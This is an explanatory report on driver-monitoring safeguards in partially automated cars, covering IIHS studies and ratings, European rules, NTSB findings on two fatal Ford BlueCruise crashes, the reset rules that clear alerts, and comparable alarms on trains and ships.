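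One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall from nine in the first week to one in the fourth may mostly reflect how that person learned rather than a general deterrent effect. The 14 participants, most of them men, cannot represent Tesla owners in general, and new users may behave differently after a year. They were also getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot. The annotators could not code where drivers were looking in about a third of the alerts that ended at A1, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

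### What the drivers learned

In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS's public summary of the study, lead researcher Alexandra Mueller said the alerts were "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". Escalations and lockouts became rarer, and drivers let alerts run for less time. In the same summary, the institute's president, David Harkey, emphasized how drivers had changed their behavior, saying that if people learn from the car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that.

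The increase in A1 alerts and the drop in escalations make more sense together if the drivers had learned roughly when an alert becomes serious. Automation complacency alone could explain the extra A1 alerts, but drivers who were only becoming more careless should also have had more escalations. Earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite found that people develop an internal timer for these alerts after fairly brief use. In a survey they also cite, regular users found the first reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. A driver can clear an A1 alert with one nudge of the wheel, while A4 disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip, so it is not surprising that drivers accepted more A1 alerts and avoided A4.

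Both readings are right about what happened, but they differ over whether it made anyone safer. Crash risk rises with the length of a lapse, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could be an improvement. But if the short lapses come often enough, the driver never watches for long enough between them to understand the traffic. The study does not establish which effect was larger, because it had no comparison group driving without alerts and measured behaviour only in the seconds around alerts, not how much of a whole trip drivers spent disengaged. It does show that a falling number of escalations is poor evidence of growing attention, because watchful drivers and well-practised ones would both produce it.

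### Alerts with consequences

If too little happens when drivers ignore the mildest alerts, a designer can attach consequences to them sooner. *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving* (Llaneras, Cannon and Green, 2017) tested this idea with 25 licensed drivers in a prototype that imitated partial automation. Earlier tests for the US car-safety regulator had used an incomplete version of the alerts. The new version added consequences for drivers who did not respond, and the study also made the car drift out of its lane unexpectedly to see how drivers reacted. The consequences substantially increased compliance with the alerts.

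This is useful evidence that a threat makes people answer a prompt, but the Autopilot users' compliance also improved, even as their hands-off time grew. Mueller and colleagues cite the same work as showing that, even when they face consequences, some drivers on a closed track disengage long enough to trigger the last-resort measures.

IIHS and the same university ran a field study of Volvo's Pilot Assist that allows a rough comparison of two alert designs. Ian Reagan and colleagues followed 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. During the three years of data collection, Volvo changed first the lane-centring feature and then the attention reminders, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. All three groups did more eating, grooming and phone use with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. The two groups with the old reminders became more distracted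 in the second half of their month. The group with the new reminders did not, although its members were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout.

The new reminders might have stopped distraction from growing, but the researchers had also changed their recruitment after the second group, taking only people who drove a lot on highways. That change alone could explain a group that started out distracted and stayed that way, and Reagan said the researchers could not attribute the differences to the software. A fair test would randomly assign different alert sequences to otherwise identical cars.

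### How IIHS tests safeguards

IIHS rates partial driving automation in part on its alert sequence. The criteria build on design recommendations in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021), and Mueller also led development of the ratings. Under IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), engineers drive each car on a flat, straight road in daylight and dry weather, at the speed limit or at 45 mph on a test track. They run nearly every test three times and count the worst result.

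Some of the tests imitate misuse. The engineers cover the camera with black foil, or drape cheesecloth over a driver's baseball cap to hide the face. They strap an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the steering wheel. To test whether the car detects busy hands, they have a driver look straight ahead while holding a foam block the size of a smartphone in both hands. The car must raise an alert within 10 seconds when someone covers the camera or the face, and within 15 seconds when the driver looks down or takes their hands off the wheel.

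To test the alert sequence, the driver looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, picks up the block and ignores everything the car does for up to 35 seconds. A colleague in the passenger seat watches the traffic. For a good rating, the car must alert the driver through two senses within 10 seconds, for example with a message and a tone. Within 20 seconds it must either add an alert through a third sense, such as a vibration or a pulse of the brakes, or begin to slow down. The limits for an acceptable rating are 15 and 30 seconds. A car that does not alert the driver through two senses within 15 seconds gets a poor rating.

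A separate category covers the final action. The car should begin an emergency slowdown within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation until they restart the car. A system needs all three for a good rating and any two for an acceptable one.

IIHS then adds up demerits. An acceptable result for driver monitoring, alerts or emergency procedures adds 5, a marginal one 15 and a poor one 30. Safety features can add up to 50, depending on whether the automation will run with the seat belt undone, or with automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention switched off. Penalties of at most 10 apply to lane changes, pulling away after a stop and whether the car lets the driver share the steering. A total of up to 9 is rated good overall, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal and anything higher poor.

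### Results for 14 systems

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. IIHS publishes the result in each category but not the totals, so the totals below come from applying the protocol's weights to those results:

| System | Driver monitoring | Alerts | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Total demerits | Overall |
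|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | 50 | Poor |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | 65 | Poor |
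| Ford lane centring, hands on | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 70 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 100 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | 110 | Poor |
| Lexus Lane Tracing Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | 120 | Poor |
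| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Poor | 125 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 130 | Poor |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 140 | Poor |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 143 | Poor |

The systems differed in how fast they reacted. Lexus Teammate gave a sound and a visual warning after four seconds and began slowing down after 16. Nissan's Navi-link system first alerted the driver through two senses at about six seconds but pulsed the brakes only at about 21, so it missed a good rating for alerts by roughly a second. Seven systems did not alert the driver through two senses within 15 seconds. Autopilot was one of them, which fits the silent first phase that Mueller and colleagues had timed at up to 15 seconds on older software. Three systems took no emergency action when the driver never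 responded.

An overall rating can hide where a system is weak. Super Cruise had good alerts and was the only system to meet every emergency requirement, but its driver monitoring was poor. The two Ford systems had the best driver monitoring of the 14 and good alerts, but each received 50 demerits for safety features. Without that category, BlueCruise would have had 23 demerits and fallen within the acceptable range. ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed a marginal rating by one demerit.

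The ratings have also aged. IIHS tested Tesla's systems on software from before a recall in December 2023. Its ratings page still listed only the same 14 systems in January 2026, and IIHS appears to have published no ratings since. Carmakers have little to lose by ignoring the ratings, because the institute's main safety award does not depend on them. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the award's requirements, which cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention. The Tesla Model Y won the award in September 2026.

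### Faster alerts in Europe

In Europe, a car must meet some of these timings before it can be sold. UN Regulation 171 covers partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance systems. In its original form, the regulation sets one sequence for drivers who look away and another for drivers who let go of the wheel.

A driver who looks away must get an alert after five seconds at the latest, normally through at least two senses. It must grow stronger within three more seconds, and within another five the car must tell the driver to take control. If nothing works, the car must begin to bring itself to a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the first escalation. A driver who lets go of the wheel must get a visual request within five seconds, and a sound or vibration 10 seconds after that. The car may delay the first request by up to five seconds if it can confirm that the driver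 is still watching the road. Measured from the start of the lapse, the latest permitted times compare with the IIHS criteria as follows:

| Standard | Alert to two senses | Next step | Car begins to slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, good | 10 seconds | Third sense or slowdown by 20 seconds | 35 seconds |
| IIHS, acceptable | 15 seconds | Third sense or slowdown by 30 seconds | 35 seconds |
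| Regulation 171, eyes off the road | 5 seconds | Stronger alert by 8 seconds, order to take control by 13 | 18 seconds |
| Regulation 171, hands off the wheel | 15 seconds | None specified | 25 seconds |

Regulation 171 is much stricter than IIHS about drivers who look away, but more lenient about lockouts. IIHS wants a lockout after a single emergency slowdown, whereas the regulation requires carmakers to disable the system only when the car has begun stopping itself more than once in a trip.

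A separate EU rule, Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, requires new cars to warn drivers who look down for too long, whether or not any automation is on. The limit is 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, and 3.5 seconds above that. On a motorway this warning comes sooner than the one in Regulation 171, but the rule does not require the car to slow down.

Even these limits are long at high speed. At 70 mph a car covers about 510 feet in five seconds and 1,850 feet in 18. In the Philadelphia crash, the stopped car was in clear view for at least 524 feet, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared could have reached it at about the time of the first alert. The European Transport Safety Council's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* criticises regulators for allowing five seconds of distraction, which it puts at 2.5 times the safe limit. The article *Level 2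 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a driver who has mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to understand the situation again, while a fatal crash can develop in a few seconds. A late alert may still save a driver who has fallen asleep on an empty road, but it won't help much with a hazard that is already close.

Meanwhile, regulators are giving the automation more freedom. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 delegates in Geneva endorsed changes that let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, including on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a further draft from March, which would revise the criteria for visual engagement and the conditions under which a car may withhold hands-on requests on highway-like roads.

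### The exemptions Tesla sought

Tesla wanted more freedom than Regulation 171 gave it, and its *Article 39* dashboard lists five exemptions it requested for FSD. The dashboard is named after the EU provision for technology that does not fit existing rules. One exemption for highways and another for other roads would let the car start manoeuvres itself without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as it could monitor them visually. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even when it had detected a distracted driver or was giving a warning. The other two concern cornering forces and driving above the detected speed limit to match other traffic.

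The third request would let a car begin a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about disengagement. The regulation forbids this, which limits what the car does while the driver is distracted. Tesla argues that such moments are rare. It examined the seven seconds before each of 513 million lane changes in North America and found a driver monitoring warning in 2.5 percent of cases and a request to look at the road in 0.6 percent. But that 0.6 percent is about three million lane changes. The figures also include only the lapses that Tesla's own system detected, so a driver who fooled the camera would appear attentive.

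To support withholding hands-on requests, Tesla reports 67 percent fewer fatigue events on highways with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It also reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Owners also choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so when driving is easier or when they feel more alert. The differences would be a good reason to tolerate some inattention if FSD itself caused them. But even a fair comparison of FSD with manual driving would not show whether FSD is safer with or without hands-on requests, which a regulator needs to know before waiving them.

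### BlueCruise and the limits of a rating

The two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated can be used to test what the IIHS ratings capture, because both involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es and the IIHS rating covers the 2021 to 2024 model years. The crashes happened on 24 February and 3 March 2024, shortly before IIHS published its results on 12 March. Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash.

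IIHS had found that Ford's systems nearly met all its monitoring requirements. They issued an alert immediately when someone covered the camera or the driver's face, but they failed one requirement, the foam-block test, because they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy. The driver in Philadelphia was probably holding a phone, so the test had identified a weakness that mattered. BlueCruise received only 5 demerits for it, because a system that monitors the eyes and head still earns an acceptable rating if it ignores the hands.

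The tests did not cover some other weaknesses. Under the protocol, the driver holds the block in front of the centre of the wheel, with eyes on the road and the camera's view clear. The driver never looks at a phone held in line with the road, although the NTSB found that Ford's system could mistake a phone in that position for the windshield. When IIHS tests inattention, the driver looks away once and never looks back. The San Antonio driver kept glancing at the road between looks at the car's screen, and those glances restarted the countdown to the next alert. IIHS also tests in daylight, whereas both crashes happened at night.

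IIHS rated BlueCruise's alerts good, but it had measured how promptly the car warns a driver who never responds. According to the system's record, the Philadelphia driver answered an alert in about three seconds, so the alert sequence did not need to continue. She hit a stationary car 23 seconds later without braking. NTSB investigators later recommended that Ford give alerts through several senses, at intervals that minimise the time drivers spend looking away. This recommendation is compatible with the good rating because it addresses drivers who respond and then stop watching again.

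The ratings still show, under repeatable conditions, whether a car reacts to a defined lapse, how soon, and whether some simple tricks defeat it. The NTSB cited the IIHS and Euro NCAP protocols, which it called more stringent, as one reason for the United States to adopt standard requirements for driver monitoring. It also criticized Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking, a problem already reflected in BlueCruise's poor result for safety features. But the ratings cannot show how real drivers will adapt over months of use, and two crashes are too few to show whether BlueCruise drivers crash more or less often than others.

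That comparison requires crash rates for systems with different ratings, which IIHS has not published alongside its results. There would also be little to compare, because only one system is rated acceptable and none is rated good. If drivers using a poorly rated system had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and better safeguards halved that rate, researchers would need about 5 billion miles with each system for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Less serious crashes are more common, so studying them would require fewer miles, but people who buy different cars also drive in different places and in different ways, which could affect crash rates too.

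IIHS does have crash data on partial automation itself, which combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology," Jessica Jermakian, the institute's senior vice president of vehicle research, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* in June 2026. Systems that prevent front crashes, by contrast, have cut front-to-rear collisions by about half. A good safeguard rating would therefore mean that a carmaker had reduced some known risks of a convenience feature, but it would not establish that the car was safer with the feature on than off.

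## What clears an alert and how much time it buys

For drivers who respond to alerts, the reset rule matters more than how soon the first warning comes, because it determines what clears the alert and how long they can look away before the next one.

A reset rule specifies the action that clears an alert, how long that action must last, and whether the system remembers earlier lapses. The snooze button on an alarm clock is a familiar example. The action is a press, it takes an instant, and most clocks keep no count of earlier presses, so a sleeper can buy nine minutes at a time all morning. In the BlueCruise version that Ford sold in 2022, the action was looking at the windshield. It had to last only 0.2 seconds, and the system then forgot everything that came before. (Some schemes also keep a record of lapses for days, but those records mainly serve to trigger penalties.)

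Dividing the time a person can look away after a reset by the time the reset takes gives a rough measure of how lenient a rule is. A BlueCruise driver could look away for five seconds after looking at the road for 0.2 seconds, a ratio of 25 to 1.

### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston after visiting a friend in San Antonio. He had bought his Ford Mustang Mach-E new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. About half an hour into the trip, he was on Interstate 10 in hands-free BlueCruise mode, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

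A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead of him, and the NTSB could not establish why. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, and he may have been unconscious. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The driver of a Chevrolet reached it first and avoided it with a quick lane change. She estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed before she saw, in her mirror, another car hit the Honda.

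That car was the Ford, which struck the Honda at 74.7 mph at 9:48 p.m. and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered. Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because false detections could make the car brake for a sign or a bridge. The emergency braking system was on but never requested braking.

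The road was straight and lit, and the traffic was light. The Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The driver told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." They found no signs of intoxication. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the directions.

The car's own records contradict him. The monitoring system had sounded alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds without a break. It also stored where he looked during the last five seconds:

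| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

He spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen, while the car covered about 440 feet. An image from two seconds before impact shows his head turned slightly to the right, with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open, consistent with a glance down at the screen. The system still rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

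The NTSB puts his total time looking away at 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This is slightly too high, because an alert 29 seconds before impact came at the end of a look that began at least five seconds earlier, mostly outside the 30 seconds. The records account for about 10 to 13 seconds of looking away within that period, not counting any looks too short to trigger an alert. The upper figures are based on an eight-second delay before each alert, which happens only when a driver is looking at the instrument panel and gets a silent warning first. This driver described looking at the central screen, so the lower figures are more likely.

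### Why Ford's system stayed silent

Ford's system was designed to warn drivers after five seconds of continuous looking away. The longest look in the table lasted 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the limit, and each look at the road restarted the countdown, so the driver never came close to triggering an alert in the last five seconds.

A limit on single glances wouldn't have caught the San Antonio driver either, unless it was very strict. US guidelines for in-car screens recommend that no single glance away from the road last more than two seconds, and each of his last three looks at the screen was within that limit. The danger was how little he saw between them, because he never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The NTSB cites a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving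 them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After looks inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. After looks longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often.

The same rule would even have allowed a driver to look away for just under five seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat the cycle, spending 96 percent of a trip looking elsewhere without an alert. Ford did require a longer look at the road after an alert if the driver had been looking far away from it, such as at the floor, but told investigators that such cases were unusual.

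### Ten seconds in thirty

Euro NCAP tests for this pattern, which it calls visual attention time sharing. In its guide for test laboratories, *Driver Status Monitoring* (2023), the test driver looks away repeatedly, for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds, on the reasoning that this is long enough to take in the whole situation. In a separate test of single long looks away, the car should warn after three to four seconds.

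None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road would have cleared the 10-second count. Whether the count would have reached 10 depends on what he did in the seconds for which no detailed record survives:

| What he did earlier | Time away counted | When the 10-second rule would have warned him |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the road for two seconds after the second alert | 4 seconds at impact | Never |
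| Did not do so after the second alert, but had done so shortly before the look that triggered it | At least 9 seconds at impact | Between 6 seconds before impact and never |
| Did not watch for two seconds at any time after the first alert | At least 10 seconds by the second alert | At least 8 seconds before impact |

So the cumulative rule might not have produced an extra warning in San Antonio, and the NTSB concludes only that Ford's failure to count repeated short glances "may have been a factor". In the last case in the table, the rule's warning might have come no earlier than the one Ford's system gave. Euro NCAP's test ends when the warning sounds, so it does not settle whether the count should then return to zero.

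The limit on single looks would have made a more definite difference. The look that triggered the second alert began at least 13 seconds before impact, so a three- to four-second limit would have triggered a warning at least 9 or 10 seconds before impact. That is one or two seconds sooner than Ford's, and the Honda had come into view by then.

A car that follows the rule also has to recognise the glances. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests that carmakers aim to detect 60 percent of scripted short-glance patterns, with no more than one false alert every 20 hours of driving. These targets are indicative, and a car can pass without meeting them.

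### How firm the European rule is

The two-second figure is not entirely fixed. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) keeps the 10 seconds in 30 but also gives points for "alternative detection strategies". Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) now lets carmakers declare how long a look at the road must last to restart the count, and the laboratory keeps its glances at the road shorter than that. A carmaker could presumably declare a value well below two seconds, although Euro NCAP reviews the whole strategy before awarding points. The laboratory also accepts a warning up to two seconds early or late.

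The protocol also allows a much more generous reset. Once the driver has acknowledged one distraction warning, the car may stop giving them for the rest of the journey if it makes its collision warning, braking or lane-keeping more sensitive whenever the driver looks away. Any change to collision warning or braking must take effect within a second of the driver's eyes leaving the road.

There is a case for this trade, because drivers dislike repeated warnings and may switch the system off, whereas an earlier collision warning bothers them only when something is in the way. Euro NCAP also drives each car on public roads and can withhold points if its alerts are seriously annoying. But more sensitive braking helps only if the car recognises the obstacle as a hazard, and in San Antonio the Ford never requested braking for the Honda.

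### A buffer that drains and refills

Euro NCAP's count treats a road look of 1.9 seconds as worthless and one of 2 seconds as a complete recovery. AttenD, an algorithm that Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström developed at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, replaces this cliff edge with a gradual one. It gives the driver a buffer, *B*, that holds at most two seconds of attention. The buffer drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road, in both cases at one second per second. For each short step of time, Δ*t*:

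looking away: *B* becomes the larger of 0 and *B* − Δ*t*

looking at the road: *B* becomes the smaller of 2 and *B* + Δ*t*

The system treats the driver as distracted when *B* reaches zero. The buffer starts refilling 0.1 seconds after the eyes return to the road, to allow for refocusing. Glances at the mirrors or speedometer do not drain the buffer for the first second, since a careful driver needs them.

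Suppose the San Antonio driver had a full buffer five seconds before impact, which is the most favourable assumption for him:

| Look | Change in the buffer | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, 1.4 seconds | 2.0 − 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Road, 0.4 seconds | 0.6 + 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Screen, 1.6 seconds | Empty after 0.9 seconds | 0 |
| Road, 0.4 seconds | 0 + 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Screen, 1.0 second | Empty after 0.3 seconds | 0 |
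| Road, 0.2 seconds | 0 + 0.1 | 0.1 |

The buffer first runs out 2.3 seconds before impact, when Ford's system rated him attentive. If the buffer had started lower, the warning would have come sooner. AttenD would also have reacted within two seconds to his earlier long look, at least 11 seconds before impact, when the Honda had only just come into view.

The rules differ most in what they allow someone who has learned to game them. If a 0.2-second glance is enough to restart Euro NCAP's limit on single looks, a driver could take four looks away of just under 2.5 seconds each, with such glances between them, before needing a two-second look at the road:

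| Rule | Longest single look away | Road look that fully clears it | Time away bought per second of watching | Most time away without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise, 2022 | 5 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 25 seconds | 96% |
| Euro NCAP, with a 3-second limit on single looks and a 2-second reset of the 10-second count | 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 79% |
| AttenD | 2 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 49% |

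Even the strictest of these lets a driver look away for almost half the trip. A stricter rule also interrupts more people who are driving well. Someone waiting to merge may need to look over a shoulder for more than two seconds in total, and the original AttenD does not account for this. A later version by the same researchers uses separate buffers for the places a driver needs to check, such as the mirrors and side roads, and adjusts them to the situation.

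### Would another warning have helped?

At 74.7 mph, a car travels 160 to 220 feet in the 1.5 to 2 seconds a driver takes to react, then about 250 feet more under hard braking. The San Antonio driver therefore needed a warning about four seconds before impact to stop short of the Honda. AttenD's warning, 2.3 seconds before impact, would have been too late for him to stop, but he might have swerved, or braked and hit the Honda at 60 to 70 mph.

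The alert 8 seconds before impact came early enough, but it did not save the driver. He must have looked up to clear it, when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and looked narrower than the full moon. Its apparent width would have grown by a third over the next two seconds, and the NTSB considers this growth the main cue that the Honda was standing still. A driver who had to keep watching for those two seconds would have had a better chance of noticing the growth than one who could look down again after a fifth of a second.

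But he might have failed to notice the Honda anyway, because he had little reason to expect a stopped car on an almost empty motorway. In test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. A longer reset can't make drivers expect trouble, even though it makes them face the road. The Chevrolet driver is the best evidence that an alert person could avoid the Honda, but she had reasons to watch the road that he lacked, since she was controlling her own speed and about to take the next exit.

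### What the NTSB asked for

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make the monitoring in its new vehicles "detect and provide warnings about accumulated short distractions over a prolonged period of time". It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new passenger vehicles capable of partial automation. Both letters also cover the timing of alerts and the monitoring's weakness with phones held in line with the road, which the Philadelphia crash exposed.

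The recommendations do not specify how many seconds of looking away from the road should trigger a warning, over what period, or how long the driver must look back at the road to clear it. A carmaker could comply by adding a cumulative count and still let a brief glance at the road erase it. The omission is understandable, since the NTSB investigates crashes and cannot write vehicle standards, but it leaves the most important choice to NHTSA and Ford.

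NHTSA has been slow to make such choices. In 2020 the NTSB asked it to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International and then require them. SAE never replied to the letter the NTSB sent it, and by July 2025 NHTSA was telling investigators that it had enough expertise to write standards alone. NHTSA presented the first results of some of its research that November. The 2026 recommendation replaces the earlier ones and drops the reference to SAE. Both it and the recommendation to Ford would apply only to new vehicles, so neither covers the cars already on the road that use the old reset rule.

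### Alerters on trains

The devices that prompt train drivers at intervals, and brake if nobody responds, make no attempt to observe where anyone is looking. On American railways such a device is called an alerter, and federal rules tie its interval to speed:

interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

At 60 mph, a train engineer gets a prompt after 40 seconds without activity, and at 40 mph after a minute. Above 20 mph, the interval shrinks as speed rises, so the train covers about two-thirds of a mile between prompts. Below 20 mph, the interval stays at about two minutes. Pressing a button resets the timer, and so does using the throttle, brakes or horn.

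An alerter keeps almost no record of earlier responses, so an engineer who has let the last 20 prompts run to the final second gets the same interval as one who answered each at once. Responding also takes very little alertness. In laboratory studies of falling asleep in the 1980s, Robert Ogilvie and Robert Wilkinson found that people kept pressing a button in response to soft tones during the lightest stage of sleep. They became slower and missed more tones, but mostly stopped responding only when they reached the next stage. An alerter's alarm is much louder than those tones, and engineers have had years of practice at silencing it, so a drowsy engineer may keep a train moving for some time before the brakes come on.

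An unconscious person can still hold down an older device that needs only constant pressure. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, in New South Wales, appears to have had a heart attack at the controls. His train had a pedal meant to stop it if he collapsed, but the weight of his legs held the pedal in place. The train left the rails on a curve at nearly twice the speed limit, and he and six passengers died. A timed prompt would probably have stopped the train if it had come soon enough, because answering it takes a new action.

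Counting normal work as a response spares people pointless button presses, but it shows they are attentive only if they do the work themselves. In August 2014 two freight trains collided head-on near Hoxie, Arkansas, killing two crew members. Federal investigators concluded that the crew of one train had fallen asleep. That train's locomotive had a sequencer that automatically repeats the horn pattern for road crossings, and each blast reset the alerter as if the crew had acted, even while both of them slept.

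### Watch alarms on ships

A ship's bridge has a similar device, the bridge navigational watch alarm system. The International Maritime Organization's 2002 standard lets the crew set an interval of 3 to 12 minutes. When the interval ends, a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 seconds it sounds in the cabin of the captain or a backup officer. After a further 90 seconds without a response (large ships may allow up to three minutes), the alarm sounds for more of the crew.

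One action resets the whole sequence, and holding the button down does not extend the interval. The standard also requires the reset buttons to be in places with a proper view of the sea. This makes the reset a little more useful than the one on a train, because the officer has to be at a window to silence the alarm. Many ships also have motion sensors that reset the timer whenever someone moves on the bridge. These spare a busy officer from interruptions, but someone shifting in a chair while dozing may also trigger them.

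The simplest way to defeat the alarm is to leave it off. In February 2015 the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed on the west coast of Scotland. The only officer on watch had been drinking, and British investigators found that nobody had switched on the watch alarm. The alarm was also off when the *Ruyter* ran onto Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland, in October 2017. The captain had been drinking and had left the bridge empty. On either ship, a working alarm would have alerted someone else, but a better reset button would have made no difference.

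A watch alarm that is switched on can still call for help too late. Early on 22 May 2025 the container ship *NCL Salten* ran ashore in Norway's Trondheim Fjord, a few metres from a house. The officer alone on watch told the police that he had fallen asleep. The grounding alone does not prove that the alarm was off or broken, because with the longest permitted interval an officer can be asleep for 12 and a half minutes before the alarm calls anyone else. At 16 knots a ship covers more than three nautical miles in that time, and in a fjord the shore is often closer. The shortest interval would cut the distance to just under one mile, but it would interrupt an attentive officer up to 20 times an hour.

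### Easy resets and demanding ones

A more demanding response would be harder to give while half asleep. An alerter could require an engineer to press whichever of several buttons lit up, or a ship's alarm could require the current heading. But these tasks take attention away from the job, and the prompt may arrive just as a signal or another vessel comes into view. Autopilot's first, silent alert caused a small version of this problem because drivers looked away from the road to read it. People also get used to demanding prompts, so an engineer who has matched lit buttons for a year may do it with little more thought than pressing a single button.

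How hard it is to clear an alert matters less than whether the job already calls for the action that clears it. Requiring a two-second look at the road adds no work for attentive drivers, who look at the road for that long throughout a trip and would rarely notice the rule. It burdens only drivers who want to look elsewhere. A button press takes the same effort from everyone, so it adds a task even for people who were already watching.

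## Lockouts, strikes and suspensions

A driver who clears every alert within seconds can keep looking away for a whole trip unless the system counts the alerts and penalises the driver for reaching a limit. Football works in much the same way. A referee can send a player off for the rest of the match, and the league records the offence and suspends players with enough offences from later matches.

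In a car, a lockout removes the automation until the trip ends. It stops the current misuse, and the threat of it discourages drivers from ignoring alerts. A strike is an entry on the driver's record. It carries no immediate penalty, but it brings a suspension closer, which gives the driver a reason to behave differently on the next trip. A suspension removes the automation for days. It targets the few drivers who keep lapsing despite lockouts and prevents them from misusing the system while it lasts.

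Tesla's scheme is the best documented, though its terms are confusing. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual as it stood in August 2026, a "strikeout" is a lockout for ignoring warnings, and five strikeouts lead to a one-week suspension. Owners and journalists usually call each strikeout a "strike".

### Certain, quick or harsh

In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that punishment deters best when it is certain and prompt, and that it need not be cruel. The economist Gary Becker put part of this idea into a formula in 1968. People compare what they gain from an offence with the penalty they can expect:

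expected penalty = *p* × *S*

The expected penalty for an offence is *pS*, where *p* is the chance that it leads to punishment and *S* is the offender's loss from the punishment. Suppose a driver pays $99 a month for FSD, so a week's suspension wastes about $23, and one in 1,000 long looks away eventually leads to a suspension. The expected penalty is then 2.3 cents a look. Some drivers would mind losing the feature far more than its price suggests, but even if their loss were ten times as large, the expected penalty would be only about 23 cents a look.

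In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but in practice the chance seems to have more effect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the risk of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. The evidence that swift punishment deters people is weaker. When Nagin and Greg Pogarsky asked students about drink-driving in 2001, a delay before the punishment made no clear difference to their answers. A Hawaiian programme that gave people on probation a short, immediate spell in jail for every violation cut new arrests by more than half in its first trial, but a later trial with about 1,500 people in four other states found no overall reduction.

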